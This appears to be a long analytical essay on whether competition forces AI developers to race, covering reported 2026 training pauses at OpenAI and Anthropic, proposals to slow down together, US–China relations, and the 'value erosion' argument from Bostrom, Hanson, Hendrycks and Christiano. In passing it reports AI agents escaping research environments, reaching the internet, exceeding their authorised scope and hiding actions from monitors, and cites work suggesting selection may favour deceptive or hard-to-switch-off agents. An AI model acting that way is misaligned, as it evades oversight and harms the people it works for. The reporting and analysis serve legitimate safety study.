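| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release; its largest planned run of this kind | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability |
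| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability; higher-risk training environments | Product releases | Several weeks for the training environments | The three break-ins |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests with teams of AI agents | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI, late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
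| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to favour whatever scored well.

Almost everything in the table comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI gave the dates of its August pause in its posts, and Anthropic described its summer restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in a report that Reuters relayed.

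OpenAI acted alone in August when it paused frontier reinforcement learning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The company's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the leading American companies are about three months apart, that is more than a quarter of the gap between them. OpenAI probably lost less time than that, because some training continued and staff could prepare for the restart.

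One of OpenAI's changes could slow its work for longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* describes a planned system that examines models' internal reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes. It would need 20% more computing power. If that applied to all of OpenAI's training, the same computers would do about 17% less training. A company under extreme competitive pressure would be reluctant to accept this unless it thought another escape would set it back more.

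There is little sign that OpenAI's rivals gained much from its pauses. An August PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, contrasted the two companies. But the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* reported that by 19 November OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses, though nobody can measure by how much. Anthropic, a main rival, had also stopped some of its work that summer, so it was not working at full speed either.

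OpenAI's restraint also followed incidents that had made continuing riskier for the company itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the August pause to the model's escape. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position might stop training purely to avoid lawsuits and new regulation. Many businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its authorised tasks, so competition for customers may also have favoured shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. These pauses show that companies can stop, but they are weak evidence that companies would stop when only outsiders would bear the harm.

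It is even harder to tell whether the pauses made OpenAI's models safer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the September repairs. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, though OpenAI said they found no easy way to do so without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training.

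METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

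### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said this would give the company time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company would delay pretraining further if the improvements were not good enough by January.

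Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half a three-month gap, though he acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for part of the delay. The staff transfers may be the larger sacrifice, since those people could otherwise have worked on making models more capable.

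A more basic problem, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, partly supports Anthropic's account. It said that the company had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. But investors also knew of the delay from the filing before Amodei presented it as leadership on safety.

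Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, without delay. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. Delaying the next model has little effect on current sales, so any loss will come later.

Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He is the only source for the size of that loss. The case also fits the policy Anthropic adopted in February, because a company with a lead can hold back without falling behind. It is therefore poor evidence of what a company would do if it were level with its competitors or behind them.

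Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which research falls into each category. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors with little or no human involvement.

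Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic tried by itself. If he thinks the longer period is right, the difference roughly shows how much competition holds Anthropic back. But the company calls its own rule an experiment and may have started with a short period for that reason.

### Proposals to slow down together

After the summer's break-ins, more than 1,000 technology employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The signers evidently thought their employers would find it hard to slow down alone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but pointed out that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

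On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. He proposed that:

- each leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

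He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, which is unsurprising when competitors agree to limit what they produce.

Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and pledged that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

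Companies have done more to carry out the proposal for embedded evaluators than any of the others. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's version as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. If he is right, competition has weakened a measure meant to make restraint easier to trust.

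On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and none of these measures requires a company to slow development. The signatories gave up little, so the accord is weak evidence that they can resist competition.

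OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested a way for companies to coordinate a slowdown and check on each other (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). They would agree not to go past a certain score on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he named no initial threshold, and the companies have no binding agreement. Pachocki also concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could keep to the limit and still pull ahead of its competitors.

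Amodei does not want AI development to stop altogether, and in the November essay he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". A pause may be infeasible because rivals would continue, which is the argument from competition. But if he would think a pause undesirable even if it included every rival, competition does not fully explain why Anthropic continues. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone. Zvi also notes that Amodei has other reasons to continue, because he expects AI to bring benefits and believes Anthropic can build it safely.

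The same question applies to Altman, who says he wants to make advanced AI widely available. When developers want the outcome they are working toward, their speed is poor evidence that anything is forcing them. This makes AI different from early farming, because Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen for farming to spread. It also means an agreement among rivals might slow development less than a model that assumes they race reluctantly would predict.

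### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials and executives often say that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. Describing it as a race can make cooperation harder and encourage people to cut corners on safety, even if no race exists. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project for everyone's benefit.

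In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was trying to reach superintelligence first, and that belief in a race could help to create one. In a stag hunt, believing that the others will race is enough to make each player race.

Amodei takes the rivalry seriously. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 interview with Schneider, he compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in every field, and expected it to strengthen a state's economy, science, intelligence services and defence. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* finds a similar view of AI as a strategic weapon in an essay he published in June 2026. If he is right about what AI could do, a government would have reason to fear a rival getting it first,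 regardless of the language either side used.

In January 2026 Amodei also called the belief that AI will inevitably end in disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes this passage and criticises Amodei's essay for committing Anthropic to racing on the expectation that others will go ahead regardless, which could also be self-fulfilling.

The United States and China compete over computer chips. On 16 November the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two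 countries' models are also fairly close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A contest over chips and markets is a race in the sense used here only if each side gains by being first and is tempted to cut precautions. China's public position is mixed evidence on whether it is in such a race. President Xi Jinping promotes open-source AI, which anyone can copy, and has said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". A government that expected the winner to take everything would have less reason to give its technology away. But a country that is behind can use free models to take customers from the leader.

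The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on some of the risks of AI. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

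According to Bessent, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoting Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

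These agreements are evidence that rivals can cooperate to some extent, but they are a weak test of restraint. A warning channel requires almost no sacrifice, and neither government has promised to develop AI more slowly. It would also be hard for outsiders to check whether a human really takes part in a military decision. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

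By Amodei's estimates, the leading American companies are closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. The United States could therefore use its own laws to ease competition among its companies, without China's agreement, as long as they kept some of their lead. If a mandatory waiting period delayed every American company by 75 days for each major new model, and each company produced two such models a year, each would lose about five months a year. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a lead of 6–12 months would disappear in about 14 to 29 months. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research while they waited.

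Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and better security against theft. But China objects strongly to the existing chip controls, so the policy that would give American companies time to slow down could also convince China's government that it is in a race.

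## The argument that competition erodes values, and what it assumes

Anthropic may be able to make up for a six-week delay, but some losses from competition could be permanent. The last step in the argument for an inevitable competitive future is that competition, if it continues long enough, replaces values that put their holders at a disadvantage with whatever wins. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, called this "value erosion" and generalised the idea from races. If intense competition tempts developers to trade safety for performance, it can also tempt them to trade away privacy, equality or anything else people value. In a later overview, Dafoe (2022) listed value erosion as one of four clusters of risk, alongside great-power war.

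The blogger Scott Alexander gave a simple version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Some rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply to ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation starve. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually every surviving rat has given up art, so the first sect no longer has an advantage, but any sect that tries to revive art dies out.

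### Bostrom's hobbyists

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described how something similar could happen to people. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has produced minds, knowledge and comfort so far. He thought this record was weak evidence. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and look back on an unbroken series of successes.

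Bostrom's first scenario begins when people can upload their minds by running detailed copies of their brains on computers. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more.

An upload that needs to do its accounts can now rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own skill. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make decisions about its personal life. Some uploads would rather do these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient than the others and gradually lose ground to them. The economy might eventually consist entirely of modules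 and combinations of modules, and be rich and technologically advanced with no conscious beings left to enjoy it.

In his second scenario the workers stay conscious, but constant repetitive work pays best. Friendship, games, art and conversation become rare or disappear, because anyone who spends time on them falls behind.

Bostrom calls agents who keep such interests and remain conscious "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are "fitness-maximisers", who do only what helps them multiply. People today can be eudaemonic partly because economies have grown faster than populations, since people reproduce slowly and often want fewer children than they could support. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and a population of uploads might double within days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most uploads could no longer afford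 to make copies.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that art and humour would survive as displays of their owner's qualities, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Auditors might also verify an upload's qualities more efficiently, as lenders today look at bank statements rather than watches. And the displays that did survive might be worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. These are reasons not to rely on display, but they do not show that it would disappear.

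Bostrom also distinguished two ways the hobbyists could lose. Their rivals might take everything they have, so that they die out, or the hobbyists might keep all their property but become a tiny minority. Suppose there are 1,000 hobbyists, who never increase in number, and 10 fitness-maximisers, who double every year. After twenty years there are more than ten million fitness-maximisers, and the hobbyists make up about 0.01% of the population. Bostrom considered this a disaster even though nobody has harmed the hobbyists, because the fitness-maximisers have used up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

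### Colonists at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already modelled a contest for resources that nobody yet owns. He asked what a region of space would look like after colonists had passed through it, and whether this could explain why astronomers see no sign of them. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up their resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever lands first keeps the star. Colonies decide for themselves how to live, and their values either differ from the start or can change.

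The colonists at the very front are those who cover the most distance per year, counting the time they spend at each star. They cannot leave immediately, because most seeds fail on the way. If a colony launches N seeds, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive on average, frontier colonists choose the strategy that

maximises x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

Here x is the distance a seed travels and T is the time from one landing to the next.

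Suppose one seed in 1,000 survives a journey of ten light years, which takes 20 years at half the speed of light. A colony that does nothing but build seeds finishes 1,000 in 100 years, so its descendants advance ten light years every 120 years. A colony that spends a third of its output on anything else needs 150 years to build them, so its descendants take 170 years to go the same distance. At any time, the slower colonists have travelled about 71% as far from home and reached about 35% of the volume, all of which the faster colonists reached first.

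Hanson concluded that frontier colonists would mainly value whatever keeps them at the frontier. He compared them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. But his model allows for other values behind the front. A later, slower wave of colonists could settle stars that the first wave found unprofitable, and a wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half as much space. Hanson acknowledged that he had not looked closely at these slower waves, or at colonies that coordinate or respect each other's property. He later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) that the mix of behaviour would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

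### Six premises

Rats, uploads and space colonists have little in common, but the argument relies on the same six premises in each case:

1. Actors differ in what they value, or come to differ.
2. They keep their values, or pass them on to copies and successors.
3. Some good values cost competitive strength.
4. Competition for resources continues.
5. It continues long enough for selection to have a large effect.
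6. What wins is worth much less than what it replaces.

Premise 1 is easy to accept. Bostrom thinks it would be very hard to prevent new differences from appearing, because minds change as they learn and combine. He also expects that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure if that let them make more copies of themselves.

Premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because values spread by selection only if enough of the next generation keeps them. If a religious group has ten children per couple but eight leave when they grow up, the two who stay only replace their parents, and the group does not grow. Digital copies might keep their originals' values much more reliably than children keep their parents' values.

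Whether Premise 3 holds can depend on the market. Alexander pointed out that a coffee plantation competes partly by pleasing its customers and attracting workers, so competition serves those people's values. If the plantation buys robots to pick the coffee, it no longer has to offer decent working conditions. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) raises the further question of how much competitive strength a civilisation loses by having good values, using a thought experiment in which a happy civilisation and a purely expansionist one colonise space side by side.

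In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is a coordination problem, as in an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and would benefit from an agreement they could trust. The other is that good values may be at a disadvantage that no agreement can remove. Carlsmith compares someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness to someone who wants to fill it with paperclips. Both can follow the same strategy until they have won their resources, so the first has no obvious disadvantage. But "locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible, would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone with plans for that galaxy would have to give them up to copy the locusts, and the locusts would have no reason to agree to slow down.

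A common reply to Alexander works better for arms-race problems than for locusts. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that 95% would give a much more hopeful result. That is plausible for arms-race problems. Suppose 10,000 people each lose $1,000 a year to a harmful practice that costs $400,000 a year to stop. Each would need to contribute only $40, and someone who cares a little about the others might do so. But a little generosity does much less against locusts, who would spend nothing on others and use the savings to expand.

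Premise 6 separates value erosion from what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. His term covers any outcome of competition that almost no one would have chosen, even if it turns out well by luck. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explained that he means what people would have chosen beforehand. Competition might produce minds that love working all the time and approve of their world. That would still be an evolutionary future if the people who came before them would have rejected it. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied does not count as an evolutionary future, as long as the leading parties could have agreed to it.

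An evolutionary future can therefore occur even if premise 6 is false, but value erosion cannot. Premise 6 does not require the future to be bad. Assadi observes that the best possible future might be many times better than a good one, and that being fit to survive is different from being morally desirable. If the two are only loosely related, competition could produce a pleasant world that falls far short of what was possible. He leaves open how good such a world would be.

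### What the argument needs from technological determinism

None of the six premises requires a fixed order of inventions. Alexander's example of the rats involves no inventions. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped changing, because he expects advanced colonists to have explored most of the useful designs already. Bostrom's first scenario requires uploading, since the hobbyists have no disadvantage until their rivals can rent modules. But the hobbyists would lose ground in the same way whether people invented uploading before or after fusion power.

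The argument also does not need the claim that artefacts determine social forms. In its strict version, that claim conflicts with premises 1 and 2. If societies with the same technology had to end up with the same institutions and values, competition would have no differences to select among, and no society could keep its values when its technology changed. The argument requires that people be able to live in more than one way, as Hanson's colonists can. They may govern themselves however they like, provided they keep up with the frontier.

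However, premises 3 and 4 together imply a form of compulsion to adopt. If good values reduce competitive strength and the competition continues, those who keep them lose ground to those who do not. In the weak form, they lose only their share of the total. In the strong form, they also lose what they already have, and must change or disappear. The weak form is enough for erosion in which 1,000 hobbyists live on undisturbed among ten million rivals. The argument needs the strong form only to conclude that the hobbyists die out.

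Bostrom doubts that the weak form would stay weak. Fitness-maximisers who became powerful enough could rob the hobbyists or influence governments to pass laws that harm them. He also expects erosion to speed up because a country that foresees a rival overtaking it may cut back its eudaemonic activities in advance.

Even the weak form of the argument requires more than a fixed loss, such as the one a country may suffer by giving up nuclear power. Selection removes a value only if holding it slows growth year after year or makes defeat more likely. Many of the losses people mention in this debate may be fixed, and it takes long records to distinguish a fixed loss from slower growth.

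A constructivist can therefore accept the whole argument. They can believe that social groups could have given every machine a different form, and still expect most of the resources to end up with the groups that spend the least on anything besides growth.

### Possible, likely and inevitable

A single realistic history in which all six premises hold is enough to show that erosion is possible, and Bostrom set out to provide roughly that. He says that he is not predicting either of his scenarios, and that there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would lead to them by default. He wanted to replace confidence in progress with agnosticism, which requires only a plausible scenario.

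Calling erosion likely requires an estimate of how often the premises all hold at once. Premises 4 and 5 are in tension, because the longer selection takes, the more likely it is that something ends the competition first. Suppose a practice spreads as in the simple growth model, and each century there is a 5% chance that something permanently ends competition, such as an enforceable settlement among all the rivals.

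| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to 99% | Chance that competition lasts that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 920 | 62% |
| 10% | 92 | 95% |

Nobody knows the chance per century, so these percentages are illustrative. But they show that someone who expects good values to be only a slight competitive disadvantage should also doubt that competition would last long enough to remove them. Digital minds that can be copied quickly make erosion more likely mainly because they could compress thousands of years of selection into decades.

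Ending the competition would not necessarily restore what it had removed. Assadi describes two ways its effects could last. If technology stops advancing, the practices that win at that level of technology may remain dominant indefinitely. Competition may also change what the actors want, so if they later gain control of their future, they will choose according to values that competition has shaped. A settlement after 500 years would therefore preserve less than one after 50.

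The claim that erosion is inevitable is much stronger. It requires that good values be a competitive disadvantage in nearly all of the histories under consideration, that the winners be worth much less, and that nothing be likely to end the competition first. Even if competition had only a 1% chance of ending each century, it would have about a 60% chance of ending within 9,200 years. Bostrom thinks that a singleton could prevent the outcome, so his argument does not support inevitability unless one can also show that a singleton will not form.

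Inevitability also requires a modest version of the claim about inventions. If a value becomes a competitive disadvantage only once a particular technology exists, that technology must arrive in nearly every history, though not in any particular order or form. If any of several inventions would have this effect, only one of them has to arrive.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi objects to gloomy readings of Alexander on which the world has always worked this way and always will. Art, friendship and leisure are still plentiful, which is good evidence that competition has not removed them so far. It is weaker evidence that they would survive in a future where minds can copy themselves, because the conditions that protect them now might not last.

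Assadi notes that people who think decision-makers have little influence over history have the most reason to worry about value erosion, but also the most reason to doubt that they can prevent it. This is a serious problem for someone who worries because they think technology follows its own course, but less so for someone who thinks the pressure comes from competitors, since competitors can sometimes agree to change the terms on which they compete.

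### Versions of the argument about AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur without genes, wherever variants exist, later generations retain earlier traits, and some variants spread more widely than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that perform badly.

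Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI agents so as not to fall behind rivals that do, and to keep the agents that get results. Agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off may sometimes get better results, so these traits could spread even though nobody asked for them. Many animals help their relatives or return favours, but he doubts that such mechanisms would lead AI systems to help humans, who would not be their relatives and might have little to offer them.

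Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders look ahead and choose which animals reproduce, and have often chosen tame and obedient ones. AI companies can likewise select for honesty and obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems technically meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that selection guided by intelligent people need not produce selfish traits, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

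The comparison with breeding seriously weakens the inference from "selection applies" to "AI systems will be selfish". It gives much less reason to think that other values will survive, because the breeders compete too. Poultry companies wanted chickens that grow quickly on little feed, and they bred birds so heavy that many have trouble walking. These chickens don't threaten their owners, but the companies put price ahead of the birds' welfare, and no company could easily have reversed this alone. Obedient AI systems could similarly help their owners win while the owners give up things that they or the public care about.

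Developers may also select for a trait they do not want. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* discusses a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can favour deception in systems that people design. But the simulated audiences were language models, and real customers might discover the deception and stop buying. A company could also train its models to avoid deception as well as to sell.

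*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), makes a different argument that does not require AI systems to be selfish or to evolve values of their own. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on humans will tend to lose to those that do not. The institutions that remain would have less reason to look after people. These changes could reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

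In this version, selection acts on companies and states, so pointing out that people design AI systems does not refute the argument. It depends more on whether institutions would stop serving people whose work they no longer needed. Governments already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners, but pensioners can vote, and most have worked and paid taxes. Their treatment is therefore only a partial test of how institutions would treat a whole population whose labour had no economic value.

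Carlsmith's talk offers another reason to doubt that losing economic usefulness would mean losing everything. He separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard can keep their children safe without being good at fighting. Similarly, AI systems might compete effectively on behalf of humans who could not compete as workers themselves. Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because the values that the AI systems serve could still be a handicap. People would also need something to pay their AI systems with, or a legal right to the systems' help. Someone who lives on wages might have neither, unlike someone who owns part of an automated company.

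## Whether competition removes costly values

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it, but one spends an extra 1% of its wealth each year on something it values, such as caring for people who cannot work. Each year its wealth falls by another 1% relative to its rival's, so after t years the ratio between them is

0.99^t

This is about 37% after a century and 0.7% after 500 years. By then the group can no longer outbid its rival for anything they both want.

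Now suppose the group saves that 1% and keeps pace for the whole 500 years, until its rival can no longer threaten it. It could then spend 99% of its wealth on its values at once and still have more left than if it had spent 1% every year. Actors who care about more than winning therefore need not lose if they can wait. But not everyone can wait, and keeping pace with a ruthless rival may mean doing many of the same things as the rival.

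### Postponing the cost

The thought experiment about a happy civilisation and a purely expansionist one comes from Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that they would be almost equally competitive. In his version, both civilisations send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star. The happy one expands as fast as it can until it reaches the most distant galaxies it will ever reach, and only then uses its resources to create good lives.

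Its probes have to carry instructions for this last stage, but any such probe already needs a vast store of information about navigation and manufacturing. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might increase that store by one part in a billion. Since data would be a small part of a probe's mass, this might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, the probe would be about a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the difference random accidents would make.

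This race has a finite length because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. If it never ended, even a delay that small would be decisive, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. In Hanson's model, colonists who spent a third of their output on things other than expansion fell far behind. Shulman's colonists avoid this by spending almost nothing on anything else until there is nowhere left to colonize.

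Postponement protects a group's share of the resources, but patient colonists may still have to burn through them as fast as their rivals do. Shulman pointed out that this burning makes less sense as fewer reachable galaxies are left to colonise, so the happy civilisation could stop it well before the last ones are taken. Suppose two civilisations each get half of the galaxies, and each burns 90% of the resources in the first four-fifths of its galaxies and none in the rest. The happy civilisation then has 14% of the original total to spend on good lives, instead of the 50% it would have had without any burning.

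In *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that evolution does not inherently favour selfishness, because an altruist has as much reason to gather resources as anyone else. He thought selfishness had done better so far because animals follow short-sighted drives rather than planning towards a distant goal. An animal with a drive to help others helps them now, and so leaves fewer descendants than one with a drive to multiply. People also pass on their values unreliably. A charitable foundation, for example, can grow only by hiring staff who have their own views. Machines that planned ahead and copied their goals exactly would avoid both problems.

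Christiano concluded that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. He therefore expected the people who care today about the world in a thousand years to have the most influence over it. People thinking about such distant times care less about their own comfort and more about their moral ideals, so he expected the future to be more altruistic than the present.

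Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that altruists who plan strategically could survive, but doubts that patience would give them an advantage. Corporations and rich people already plan well enough to gain political influence, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would also be as patient as any altruist. He adds that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are a side effect of evolution, and competition could still weed these out. His best guess is that the mix of selfish and altruistic motives among powerful people will stay roughly as it is now. He has no model that predicts this, but he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because equally convincing arguments for the opposite conclusion are often easy to construct.

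### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes the assumption that for any strategy an AI system that does not share human goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain a similar amount of influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can decide later what to do with it. The name comes from the strategy-stealing argument in mathematics, which proves that in some games the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy any such strategy and use it first.

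If the assumption is true, people who start with most of the world's resources should end up with most of the influence over its future. Christiano did not claim that it is exactly true, and he listed ways it could fail:

- It may be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to check. A company can measure its profit every quarter, but it is much harder to measure whether people are becoming wiser.
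- Rivals with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
- People have to survive, and keep thinking clearly, to work out what they want. An AI system with a fixed goal doesn't need anyone to do this.
- Some values may be easier to argue for than others, which matters as long as people have power and can change their minds.
- An actor that minds destruction less can gain more by threatening it.

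Threats are a problem for the original argument because it is about games in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. In a war that could destroy everything, both sides can lose, and the side that cares more about survival may have to give way.

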